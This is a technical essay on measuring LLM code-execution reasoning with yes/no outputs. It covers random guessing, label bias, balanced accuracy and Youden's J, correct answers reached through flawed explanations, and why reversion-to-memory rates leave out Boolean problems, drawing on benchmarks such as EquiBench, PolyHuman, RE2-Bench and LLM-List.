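In *A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Liu and Jabbarvand (2025) sorted the output predictions of six older models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by type. The 1,450 programs came from four benchmarks, including CRUXEval and HumanEval. The models did better on simple types, such as integers, strings and Booleans, than on lists, tuples and decimals. Liu and Jabbarvand suggest that lists and tuples are harder because a model has to get several items right. CWM, by contrast, does much better on lists than on strings.

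Guessing could explain part of the older models' success on Booleans, but not on strings. The scoring also favored guessing, because when several test frameworks covered the same program, Liu and Jabbarvand counted the model's answer as correct if it was right in any of them. Two independent random guesses at a Boolean have a 75% chance of including the right answer, compared with 50% for one guess.

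The models recognized what type of answer to give more than 80% of the time. If a model recognizes that the answer is a Boolean only 80% of the time, its chance of guessing correctly falls from 50% to 40%.

Roy and colleagues compared models' performance on single statements taken from real software. Models did well on Boolean expressions and badly on arithmetic and calls to libraries. They also did well on statements that assign a constant, such as `c = 100`, where the answer is in the code and models don't need to guess. The Boolean questions could be nearly as easy. For example, one gives the value of `datemode` as 0 and asks whether `datemode not in (0, 1)` is true.

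In another test, broad categories replaced exact values. An integer becomes one of five, such as "zero" or "positive large", and a list is either empty or non-empty. After seeing three worked examples, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 chose the right category 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random baseline. That baseline is too low because it picks from the categories for all types, while a guesser that recognizes the output as a list has only two to choose from. Without examples, the same model scored 24.7%, and models in general did better on categories than on exact values only after seeing examples.

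### Branch prediction in RE2-Bench

The RE2-Bench benchmark takes programs from older test sets and open-source projects and sorts them into simpler and harder groups using nine measures of complexity. To test branch prediction, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, marked the conditions in 100 programs from each group and asked models whether the program takes each branch. A model scored on a program only if it got every branch right. The researchers tested two versions of each of five models, in most cases one with more reasoning and one with less.

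| Task | Simpler programs | Harder programs | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branch prediction | 71.5% | 22.9% | 48.6 points |
| Loop prediction | 41.1% | 20.2% | 20.9 points |

Liu and colleagues remark that random guessing may help the models on the simpler programs, which usually have only one condition to judge. In loop prediction, the model must give the values a loop goes through. These are harder to guess and probably also harder to work out, because one mistake can make the answer wrong.

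Guessing could account for much of the larger fall in branch prediction. Random guessing gets one branch right half the time, but gets all of five independent branches right only 1/32 of the time, or about 3%. A model that worked out 20% of the programs, whether they had one branch or five, and guessed on the rest would score 60% on programs with one branch and 22.5% on programs with five. Its score would fall by 37.5 points with no change in its ability to follow code.

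If every simpler program had one branch and every harder one had five, the actual averages would correspond to s = 0.43 and s = 0.20, a fall of 23 points, which is close to the fall for loops. This is only a rough illustration, because real programs vary in their number of branches and the branches often depend on each other.

Liu and colleagues also give partial credit for the share of branches a model gets right in each program. Models averaged 48.75% on the harder programs, where coin flips would average 50%. Excluding an early version of CWM, which scored 23.4%, raises the average only to 51.6%. But the models got every branch right in 22.9% of the harder programs, which coin flips would rarely do in programs with many branches, so an average near 50% doesn't mean they were guessing. Their mistakes may have clustered, since a model that misjudges an outer condition will often get the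 conditions inside it wrong too.

Partial credit can also reward guessing on answers that look too complex to guess. In one RE2-Bench example, the input is an object with seven values, five Booleans and two strings. A model asked to predict such an object receives its structure and fills in the values. Four of the five Booleans are False, so answering False to all five earns 4/7 of the credit, or 57%, without reading the program. Under the strict rule, which requires every value to be correct, the same answer scores zero.

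## How models give correct yes/no answers without sound reasoning

The know-or-guess model treats every correct answer reached without sound reasoning as a 50/50 guess. Real models can also get yes/no questions right by favouring one answer, or by making a mistake that happens not to change the answer.

### Label bias

Label bias is a model's tendency to give one of the two answers regardless of the problem. Half of EquiBench's program pairs are equivalent, so a model that calls every pair equivalent scores 100% on the equivalent pairs, 0% on the rest, and 50% overall, the same as random guessing.

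EquiBench (Wei et al.) reports separate accuracies for equivalent and non-equivalent program pairs in two of its six categories. On pairs of GPU programs, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 50.7% overall. It recognized 99.0% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 2.5% of the equivalent ones, so it was answering No almost every time.

Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, split all their results this way. Their dataset, PolyHuman, consists of people's C++, Java and Python solutions to programming-contest problems. For each problem and language, they randomly picked two solutions that passed all the contest's tests and one that failed. Two passing solutions count as equivalent, and a passing and a failing one count as non-equivalent. Pairing solutions within and across languages gives 15 sets, six of equivalent pairs and nine of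 non-equivalent ones. They tested models on 500 pairs from each set, asking the same yes/no question every time.

Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 51% on the two parts of EquiBench that Sun and colleagues used for comparison. On PolyHuman's same-language pairs, it answered Yes to nearly everything, so it got 100% of the equivalent pairs right but only 2% to 3% of the non-equivalent ones.

OpenAI's GPT-o4-mini leaned the other way, towards "non-equivalent", but much less strongly. It got 80% of the equivalent Python pairs right and 93% of the non-equivalent ones. Llama-3.1-8B leaned towards "equivalent", getting 98% of the equivalent Python pairs right and 7% of the others, although one passage in the paper describes the Llama models as also leaning towards "non-equivalent".

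### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Let $A_T$ be a model's accuracy on the problems whose answer is True (or Yes), and $A_F$ its accuracy on the rest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and Youden's J is their sum minus 1:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{A_T + A_F}{2}, \qquad J = A_T + A_F - 1$$

J is 1 for a model that is always right, −1 for a model that is always wrong, and 0 for any guesser that ignores the problem, such as a coin flipper or the base-rate guesser. If the guesser answers True with probability p, then $A_T = p$ and $A_F = 1 - p$. These add up to 1, so J is 0.

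On PolyHuman's Python pairs, J is 0.80 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.73 for GPT-o4-mini and 1.00 + 0.02 − 1 = 0.02 for Mistral-7B. The same calculation for some of the other models gives:

| Model | Equivalent pairs | Non-equivalent pairs | Balanced accuracy | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 86.5% | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66% | 93% | 79.5% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 50% | 71% | 60.5% | 0.21 |
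| CodeLlama-13B | 30% | 76% | 53% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78% | 28% | 53% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 7% | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 51% | 0.02 |

CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.2-3B lean in opposite directions and have the same J. Neither can do much to tell equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones.

When a test has equal numbers of each answer, balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy, so Mistral-7B's 51% on EquiBench was a sign that it had almost no skill. Its accuracy on each class also shows that it wasn't guessing Yes and No with equal probability. When the numbers are unequal, plain accuracy can mislead. PolyHuman has nine non-equivalent sets and six equivalent ones, so always answering No would score 60% over all 15 sets, and always answering Yes would score 40%. Pooled this way, CodeLlama-13B scores 56% and Mistral-7B 41%, even though their J values over the same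 sets are close, at 0.05 and 0.02.

J also fits neatly into the know-or-guess model. Suppose a model works out a share s of the problems, whichever answer is correct, and says True with probability p on the rest. Then

$$A_T = s + (1-s)p, \qquad A_F = s + (1-s)(1-p)$$

and adding them gives J = s. The lean cancels out. For GPT-o4-mini on Python pairs, this would mean that it worked out 73% of them. Solving for p gives 0.26, so it would have said Yes to about a quarter of the pairs it couldn't work out.

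The result changes if one answer is easier to work out than the other. With shares $s_T$ and $s_F$ for the two kinds of problem, J becomes

$$J = (1-p)\,s_T + p\,s_F$$

A model that always says True when it is stuck has p = 1, so its J depends only on how many False problems it can work out. In the earlier `has_duplicates` example, the model spotted 20 repeats by reading the lists and answered True to everything else. It got every list with a repeat right and every other list wrong, so its J is 0. A J of 0 means that a model's answers carry no information about the correct ones, but the model may still have reasoned its way to some of them.

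This asymmetry is probably common. One repeated value is enough to show that `has_duplicates` returns True, but showing that it returns False requires checking the whole list. Similarly, a single input on which two programs differ shows that they are not equivalent, but equivalence has to hold for every input.

A precise estimate of J also requires a reasonable number of problems of each kind. With 500 pairs on each side, the standard error for GPT-o4-mini's J is about 0.02. The error would be several times larger on a set as small as CRUXEval's Boolean problems, and a very uneven split between True and False would raise it further.

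### What the lean depends on

A model's bias toward Yes or No can reverse from one set of questions to another, so no single correction for it would work on every benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B answered Yes to almost every PolyHuman pair. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, it answered No to almost every pair of GPU programs, getting 2.0% of the equivalent pairs and 97.5% of the others right. It did the same on pairs of assembly programs, getting 1.0% of the equivalent pairs and 100% of the others right. Mistral-7B showed skill on the assembly programs, getting 87.0% of the equivalent pairs and 60.5% of the others right, for a J of 0.475.

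How the programs look may explain part of this. Wei and colleagues attribute the No answers to their equivalent pairs looking very different, because compilers and similar tools had heavily restructured the code. In PolyHuman, both programs are attempts at the same contest problem, and the prompt includes the problem, which might encourage a Yes. The wording of the prompts also differed between the two studies.

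After accounting for the correct answer, problem difficulty and program length, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-o4-mini was more likely to answer Yes when two programs had similar code. Judging by similarity often gives the right answer. It helped GPT-o4-mini recognize equivalent pairs, but it also led the model to accept some non-equivalent ones.

Resemblance between programs can't fully explain the correct answers, though. SeqCoBench consists of very short Python programs, and many of its non-equivalent pairs differ by only a small edit. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 84% on it with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, which gives a J of 0.68. The same model could barely distinguish equivalent from non-equivalent pairs among PolyHuman's longer programs.

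GPT-o4-mini was also worse at telling equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones on harder contest problems. From the easiest problems to the hardest, its rate of saying Yes fell from 83.0% to 54.2% on equivalent pairs and rose from 5.5% to 33.3% on non-equivalent pairs. J, the difference between the two rates, therefore fell from 0.78 to 0.21. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the model says Yes 44% of the time at both difficulty levels, so checking only its overall Yes rate would miss this change.

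GPT-o4-mini seems to have sometimes guessed at random. Sun and colleagues gave it 900 pairs three times each, and its answer changed between runs on 162 of them (18%). Three 50/50 guesses disagree 75% of the time, so guessing on 24% of the pairs would produce that much change. This is close to the share of pairs, about 27%, that GPT-o4-mini couldn't work out under the know-or-guess model. The match may be partly a coincidence, since a model can also change its answer because it reasons badly in one run and well in the next.

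Some of GPT-o4-mini's apparent lean towards No comes from errors in the dataset. Out of 900 pairs, the researchers examined 81 that the model got wrong in at least two of the three runs. In 17 of them, the model was right to say that the programs were not equivalent. Usually the contest problem accepted several outputs, so two programs could both pass and still print different things. The dataset labelled 360 of the 900 pairs equivalent, so these errors alone lower the model's measured accuracy on those pairs by almost 5 percentage points, without affecting its accuracy on the others.

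### Correct outputs with flawed explanations

Balancing the True and False answers in a benchmark helps detect a model that always says True, but not one that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. To find such cases, researchers have asked models to explain their answers and then checked the explanations.

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) examined the reasoning behind correct output predictions. They gave six small models 479 contest programs from LiveCodeBench and asked for the output and an explanation. Experts then read the explanations for the correct outputs. The plan was to sort these into sound reasoning, flawed reasoning and guesses, but the results combine the last two because an expert can't easily tell flawed reasoning from a guess with a bad explanation.

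| Model | Correct outputs | Share of those with flawed reasoning | Correct with sound reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.0% | 12.8% | 54% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 16.1% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 | 41.1% | 60.9% | 16% |
| CodeGemma | 38.6% | about 50% | about 19% |
| GraniteCode | 34.0% | 42.3% | 20% |
| Mistral | 32.0% | 49.7% | 16% |

The last column is the first multiplied by the share with sound reasoning. Llama 3.2 beats GraniteCode by 7 points on correct outputs but falls below it when only those with sound reasoning count. In a later revision of the study, which covers nine models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, 0.2% to 55.1% of correct outputs were based on flawed reasoning, depending on the model.

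Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't break these rates down by output type, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from Booleans. Random guessing on Booleans is unlikely to explain all of it. Mistral gave correct outputs with flawed reasoning on about 16% of the programs. Guessing gets about half of Boolean outputs right, so at least 32% of the programs would have to return a Boolean for guessing alone to produce that rate.

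Still, both of the examples that the paper prints of correct answers with flawed reasoning come from one Boolean function:

```python
def isAcronym(words, s):
    return s == "".join([w[0] for w in words])
```

Given the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", the function joins the words' first letters into "aa", compares that with "a" and returns False. Mistral answered False, but its explanation was that "apple" doesn't start with "a". CodeGemma also answered False, after an explanation that confused the acronym with the words. Neither explanation would have led to "aa" if the task had been to give the joined string.

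The same function shows a problem with the study's design. Four of the six models could try again up to five times after a wrong answer, but telling a model that its Boolean answer is wrong reveals the right one. GraniteCode first answered True for this input, then switched to False when told that it was wrong. Its new explanation was that the first letters of the words spell "an". The paper presents this as an example of sound reasoning reached through feedback, but the explanation is no better than Mistral's. If the experts passed many explanations like it, the true rates of flawed reasoning are higher than those in the table.

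### Correct verdicts about security flaws

*Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 228 pieces of code from real software, half with a known security flaw and half with the flaw fixed. The models had to give a yes/no verdict on whether each piece was vulnerable and explain why. Each model saw every piece twice, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of flaw to look for, which gave 4,560 verdicts.

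GPT-5 judged whether each explanation matched the real cause of the flaw. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, it found wrong reasoning behind 725, or 30.3%. The rate was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of flaw. Two of the researchers checked 400 of GPT-5's judgments by hand. They disagreed with 9.0% of the judgments where GPT-5 found wrong reasoning and 1.5% of those where it found a match. If the same error rates hold for the correct verdicts, correcting for them lowers the 30.3% only to about 29%.

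A rate of 30% is surprisingly low for models that got only 52.5% of the verdicts right, which on a balanced test is a J of 0.05. If they had worked out 5% of the cases and guessed at random on the rest, about 90% of their correct verdicts would have been lucky.

There are at least two ways to reconcile the figures. The models' wrong verdicts may have come from systematic errors more often than from guessing, in which case there would be no matching number of lucky correct verdicts. Or the reasoning behind some lucky verdicts may have been mistakenly judged sound. That mistake would be easier to make with fixed code, because a model that answers "safe" doesn't have to name a cause.

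Sound reasoning about vulnerable code requires identifying the actual flaw, but a model that labels most code vulnerable will flag most vulnerable code without doing so. Llama-3.1-8B showed both this label bias and bad reasoning. With the basic prompt, it flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable pieces but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%.

Lu and colleagues found that correct verdicts often come with wrong explanations, but they used only yes/no verdicts, so their study can't isolate the effect of having only two possible answers. Researchers could also use pairs such as `unique` and `has_duplicates` here, and compare how often correct outputs for each function come with flawed traces.

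Even a model with high accuracy can give faulty explanations for its answers. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions. GPT-5.2 caught 96.1% of them with reasoning on and 96.2% with it off. Its explanations were almost always correct with reasoning on but contained some mistakes with it off, a difference that isn't visible from accuracy alone.

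### Whether an explanation shows how the model got its answer

All of these studies judge a model's reasoning by what it writes, which may differ from what it computes. This is a serious objection to the exact rates. Several of the replies that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska print give the answer before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have produced the answer. In one, GPT-5.2 was asked for the largest product of any group of numbers from −4, −5 and −4, which is 20. It answered 80, then correctly calculated in its explanation that the product of all three is −80.

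Having the model write its reasoning before its answer helps, but the written steps still may not match how it reached the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examined how Gemma-2-9B continues from reasoning that contains an error. Some continuations used the correct value without mentioning the error. A reader grading the written steps would find an error that the model had, in effect, already corrected.

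The study also found that a model judge's agreement with human annotators depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. On 419 continuations that the annotators agreed about, the judge's agreement with them ranged from 20.3% to 84.2% across four versions of its prompt.

Judges can err in the other direction when they know that the final answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gave models flawed solutions that end in the correct answer, and sorted the ways a model might accept the flawed solution. It might solve the problem itself, see that the answers match and not check the steps, or it might notice something odd and invent a rule to justify it. The researchers used another model for the sorting, and it wasn't very reliable either. It recognized 76% of the evaluations that human annotators had classed as solving the problem independently, and 71% of those classed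 as following the steps.

A model can give a flawed explanation after reasoning well or a good one after guessing, so the rates could be too high or too low. They are better evidence about whether a person can trust a model's explanation than about what happened inside the model.

Reasoning can also be tested without looking at explanations, by changing the program and checking whether the model's answer changes. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska rewrote programs in ways that don't affect the output, such as renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy on LiveCodeBench stayed between 55% and 62% for each kind of rewrite, but it got 93% of the programs right in at least one version, so many of its answers changed between equivalent programs. Guessing inflates that 93% figure, as it does pass@k. With 11 versions of a program, the most that any had, a coin flipper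 would get a Boolean right at least once more than 99.9% of the time. The later revision reports that even the best models, which also had the soundest explanations, lost up to 70% of their performance on rewritten programs.

The opposite test is to make a small edit that does change the behaviour. When Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini whether two GPU programs were equivalent, it correctly answered Yes. One of the programs contained two instructions that make parallel threads wait for each other. The researchers then created two new pairs, removing the first instruction in one and the second in the other. Either change lets some threads read or overwrite data at the wrong time, so neither new pair is equivalent. The model still answered Yes to both, and identified the difference only after a hint about the missing instructions. Its original correct answer evidently hadn't depended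 on those instructions.

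## Why reversion rates leave out Boolean problems

If someone edits a program so that its output changes, and a model still gives the old output, the model may be answering from memory of the original. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) measured how often models answer with the output of the other version of a program, such as the original's output when given the edited one. They call this reversion. Their reversion rates leave out every problem with a Boolean output, because any wrong True or False on those problems matches the other version's output and so counts as a reversion.

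### How Yang and colleagues measured reversion

Yang and colleagues use three sets of Python programs, which they expected to differ in familiarity to a language model. LLM-List has 112 common list operations, such as merging and slicing. GPT-4o suggested most of them, and wrote the code and three test inputs for each. DSL-List has 100 programs that a sampler assembled at random from a small language of list operations, also with three inputs each. Nobody would have a reason to write these functions, so they are unlikely to appear in training data. LeetCode consists of people's solutions to programming contest problems, 184 from before the models' training data ended (the cutoff) and 190 from after.

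Yang and colleagues then looked for a mutated version of each program, which differs from the original by one small edit. The edit swaps an arithmetic, comparison or logical operator, replaces a keyword (`continue` with `break`, for example), or changes a number. For each program and input, they tried every such edit and kept the mutated programs that ran without an error and returned a different output from the original. From these they chose the one whose set of executed lines was most similar to the original's, so that the edit wouldn't make the program trivial. If no edit qualified, they dropped the original program.

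The LLM-List function `slice` copies the items whose position satisfies `i >= start and i < end`. Given the list `[10, 20, 30, 40, 50]`, a start of 2 and an end of 5, it returns `[30, 40, 50]`. The mutated version uses `i > start` instead of `i >= start` and returns `[40, 50]`.

Ten models, released between November 2023 and March 2025, saw the two versions in separate prompts, which told them to execute the program exactly as written, even if it was incorrect. Each model answered five times per program. This gives four measures: correctness on the originals, correctness on the mutated programs, and the reversion rate on each. Here are five of the models on LLM-List:

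| Model | Correct on originals | Correct on mutated | Reversion on originals | Reversion on mutated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 2.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 80.1% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| o3-mini | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder-33B, from 2023, gave the original program's output for more than half of the mutated programs, and for 77% of those around 15 lines long. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, never reverted. Yang and colleagues conclude that the older models relied heavily on matching familiar patterns and that the newest models at the time could reason about unfamiliar code.

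### Why a reversion suggests recall

A model can get the mutated `slice` wrong in many ways, and most of them produce neither `[40, 50]` nor `[30, 40, 50]`. If it answers `[30, 40, 50]`, a natural explanation is that it recognized a slicing function and gave what slicing normally returns.

The random programs in DSL-List support this reading, since a model has no familiar version of them to revert to. DeepSeek-Coder-33B reverted on 7.6% of the mutated programs there and 7.0% of the originals, so the direction of the edit made almost no difference.

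In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether the originals were more familiar to the models. They showed each model both versions of a program, without mentioning that one was an edit of the other, and asked it to predict the output of whichever it was more confident about. The models picked the original between 79% and 99% of the time on LLM-List and about half the time on DSL-List.

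Variable names seem to be one of the cues. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) kept the programs but changed the inputs so that the published output was no longer correct, and they left out True/False outputs. On LiveCodeBench programs, GPT-4o still gave the published output in 13 cases. This fell to 5 when they replaced the names in the code with strings that are hard to tell apart, and to 2 when they used misleading names. GPT-4o made more mistakes with the hard-to-tell-apart names, so if the matches had been accidental, those names should have produced more of them.

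A reversion doesn't prove that the model had stored the output, though. The model might trace the mutated `slice` step by step but read `>` as `>=`, because slicing functions usually have `>=` there. Familiarity would still have kept it from following the program as written, but it would have traced most of the program correctly.

A low reversion rate doesn't rule out help from memory either. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in Wikipedia passages with invented ones. All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, but depending on the model, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers were the real-world answer. Familiar material evidently made the reasoning easier without supplying the answer. *RepoReasoner* (2026) found that every model it tested predicted outputs less accurately on rewritten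 code, and attributes this to memorization, but accuracy alone can't show whether the models had been recalling outputs or found unfamiliar code harder to follow.

### On a Boolean, every error is a reversion

With the input `[4, 7, 4, 1, 7]`, `has_duplicates` checks whether 3 is less than 5 and returns True. The filter rejects changing `<` to `<=` because the function still returns True, but accepts changing `<` to `>` because the function then returns False.

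Suppose a model is given the version with `>` and answers True. It may have recognized a function for finding duplicates and ignored the edit. It may also have guessed at random, mixed up the two sides of the comparison, or answered True because it answers True to everything. All of these count as reversions because the only possible wrong answer is the original function's output.

The argument holds for any Boolean problem. Let $y$ be the original's output and $y'$ the mutated program's output. The filter guarantees that $y \neq y'$. If both are Booleans, a wrong True/False answer to the mutated program can only be $y$, and a wrong True/False answer to the original can only be $y'$. So for each version,

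$$\text{reversion rate} = 1 - \text{correctness}$$

apart from answers that are neither True nor False, such as one that the model never finishes. Those are errors without being reversions.

Yang and colleagues say that excluding Boolean problems makes the reversion rate more meaningful, because it no longer counts cases where a model "simply produces an incorrect result".

Including the Booleans can change the rate a lot. Suppose there are 100 mutated programs, 80 with non-Boolean outputs and 20 with Boolean outputs. The model reverts on 10 of the 80. It guesses on all 20 Booleans and gets 10 wrong, which count as reversions. With the Booleans included, the reversion rate is (10 + 10)/100 = 20%. Without them, it is 10/80 = 12.5%. Even if the model had never reverted on the other 80 programs, its guesses would have produced a rate of 10%.

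The Booleans don't always push the rate up. If the same model had got only one of the 20 wrong, including them would give 11/100, or 11%, which is lower than 12.5%. In general, with a share $b$ of Boolean problems, the combined rate is

$$(1 - b) \times \text{reversion rate on non-Booleans} \; + \; b \times \text{error rate on Booleans}$$

so it mixes two different quantities in proportions that depend on the benchmark. Two models with the same tendency to revert could get different rates because one of them is worse at Boolean problems.

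Label bias causes a worse distortion, because it can look just like recall. Mutation flips every Boolean output, so if 70% of the originals return True, only 30% of the mutated programs do. A model that always answers True then gets 70% of the originals right and 30% of the mutated programs right. Its reversion rate is 70% on the mutated programs and 30% on the originals. A model that remembers the originals would be expected to produce the same figures, but this model's answers don't depend on the program at all. LLM-List could plausibly have a similar skew toward True, because its inputs came from a language model that may well have produced more examples on which a check succeeds.

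### The same problem in related measures

Researchers were counting answers of this kind before anyone applied the idea to mutated programs. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, edited passages that a model was supposed to read. In one, the country on which the United States declared war in 1917 became Taiwan instead of Germany. They took the questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

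$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. Answers that match neither are not counted. One model, trained on questions about news articles, repeated the original answer up to 75% of the time.

Vo, Dang and colleagues did something similar with pictures in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog. Their bias rate is the share of all answers that match the familiar fact. Tighidet and colleagues instead report a shortcut rate, the share of wrong answers that match the original.

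| Measure | Share of what? | Value on True/False answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversion rate | All answers | Error rate |
| Bias rate | All answers | Error rate |
| Memorization ratio | Original and substitute answers | Error rate |
| Shortcut rate | Wrong answers | 100% |

The problem is worst for the shortcut rate, which would be 100% on True/False questions for any model that always answered True or False and made at least one mistake.

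The choice of denominator also matters when the answers aren't Booleans. *CounterCount* (2026), another test with altered images, reports that models gave the familiar count in 39.1% of their answers, which was 77% of their errors. Likewise, DeepSeek-Coder-33B's 54.0% reversion rate on mutated LLM-List programs accounts for roughly 86% of its errors, and the 86% is the figure comparable to the 1.0% to 3.2% in *MemoReason*.

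*CounterCount* got those figures from multiple-choice questions, where a guesser fairly often picks the familiar count by chance. It also asked the questions without options, which makes a chance match less likely, and the familiar count still made up 39.3% of the answers. This check isn't possible for a Boolean problem, which has no open-ended version.

### Adding reversion to the know-or-guess model

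Besides the share s of problems that a model works out, reversion needs a second share, r, for the mutated programs on which the model gives the original's output from memory. It guesses on the remaining 1 − s − r. With K possible answers, a guess has a 1/K chance of being right and also a 1/K chance of matching the original's output. On mutated programs, then,

$$\text{correct} = s + \frac{1 - s - r}{K}, \qquad \text{reversion} = r + \frac{1 - s - r}{K}$$

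For Booleans, K = 2 and these become

$$\text{correct} = \frac{1 + s - r}{2}, \qquad \text{reversion} = \frac{1 - s + r}{2}$$

Both depend only on the difference between s and r, so we cannot determine the two shares separately, however many Boolean problems of this kind we use.

Consider a model that works out 40% of the programs and reverts on 20%, and another that works out 20% and never reverts:

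| Possible answers | Shares | Correct | Reversion | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean | s = 0.4, r = 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Boolean | s = 0.2, r = 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Five | s = 0.4, r = 0.2 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Five | s = 0.2, r = 0 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| Too many to guess | s = 0.4, r = 0.2 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Too many to guess | s = 0.2, r = 0 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The two models get identical scores on Boolean problems, although one can follow twice as many programs as the other. Their scores differ when there are five possible answers, and when there are too many for guessing to work, the scores are s and r.

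The last column shows why. It counts answers that match neither version, which can only come from guesses. With five options, three-fifths of guesses match neither version, so 24% in that column means the model guessed on 40% of the programs. A fifth of those guesses, or 8 points, match each version, and subtracting 8 points from 48% and 28% recovers s = 0.4 and r = 0.2. With Booleans the column is always empty, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model guessed.

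### Accuracy below 50%

Boolean problems can still reveal reversion when it is common. The formula for correct answers falls below one half exactly when r is greater than s. Under these assumptions, a score reliably below 50% therefore means that the model reverts on more programs than it works out. If its accuracy is a, r must be between 1 − 2a and 1 − a. For example, an accuracy of 35% means that r is between 30% and 65%.

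Psychologists use the same logic to catch people who fake memory loss. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which every question about an event offers one right and one wrong answer. Someone who remembers nothing gets about half the questions right, so anyone who scores well below half must know the right answers to avoid them. In laboratory studies, the test catches only 40% to 60% of fakers, largely because many deliberately mix right and wrong answers.

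A language model can revert often and still score 50% if it works out the output of as many programs as it reverts on. For example, with s = r = 0.3, its expected accuracy on mutated Boolean programs is exactly 50%. A score near 50% therefore doesn't show whether r is zero.

Small samples also make reversion hard to detect. Random guessing gets five or fewer of 20 problems right about 2% of the time, so a score of 25% on 20 problems would be fairly good evidence of reversion, but 35% would not. Even strong reversion may go unnoticed on a larger set. DeepSeek-Coder-33B's rates on LLM-List suggest that s was about 0.37 and r about 0.54, which would give it an accuracy of about 42% on mutated Boolean programs. On 100 such programs, a score has to be 41% or lower to be convincingly below chance (random guessing scores that low about 4% of the time), and this model would score that low in only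 about half of all tests.

The signal is strong in results from Vo and colleagues. One of their questions has a yes/no answer, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Five vision models from 2025 all scored 100% on unaltered images, where the answer was Yes, but averaged 25.11% on altered images, where it was No. The formula then gives an r between about 50% and 75%.

However, a tendency to answer Yes would have had the same effect, since the correct answer for every altered image was No. The neutral questions are better evidence. When Vo and colleagues asked how many legs an animal with an extra leg had, the models were right 2.12% of the time. Across all seven of the benchmark's tasks, 75.70% of answers to neutral questions matched the answer the researchers had predicted from familiar facts or patterns.

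### What the published reversion rates leave open

Yang and colleagues left Boolean problems out of the reversion rates but kept them in the correctness scores. The two rates therefore have different denominators and can add up to more than 100%. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B chose to reason about the mutated version of an LLM-List program, it was correct 40.0% of the time and reverted 69.2% of the time, a total of 109.2%.

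Neither rate is wrong. The model chose the mutated version in only 3.2% of cases, so both rates come from very few answers. They would fit a total of 15 answers, two to Boolean problems and 13 to non-Boolean problems. Both Boolean answers would be correct, as would four of the others, and the remaining nine would be reversions. Counting the Boolean answers would lower the reversion rate from 69.2% (nine of 13) to 60% (nine of 15).

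The paper doesn't report how many problems the exclusion removed, or what the reversion rates would be with the Booleans included. The exclusion removed nothing from DSL-List, because all of its programs return lists. It may have removed some problems from LLM-List, because the prompt that produced the functions asked for ones that return "a list, integer, or boolean".

The correctness scores do set an upper limit on the missing rates. A reversion is always an error, so the reversion rate over all problems can't exceed the error rate. GPT-4o got 19.9% of the mutated LLM-List programs wrong, so including the Booleans could have raised its reversion rate from 16.0% to at most 19.9%. The limit for o3-mini is 0.1%. DeepSeek-Coder-33B's rate could have risen from 54.0% to at most 62.7%. Yang and colleagues' main finding, that reversion was common in the older models and had almost vanished in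 the newest, would still hold with the Booleans included.

Leaving out Booleans doesn't remove every accidental match. One LeetCode program returns 3 before the edit and 4 after it. If only the numbers from 1 to 5 are plausible, a model that guesses evenly among them gives the other version's output one time in five. The real rate is probably higher, since one-character edits often change a count by one, and so do ordinary tracing mistakes. Short lists can also match by accident. One pair of DSL-List programs returns `[1]` and `[3]`, and the inputs in that dataset contain only the digits 0 to 5. This may be why DeepSeek-Coder-33B reverted on 7% of those programs, even though they have no familiar version to recall.

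### Reversion on the originals as a control

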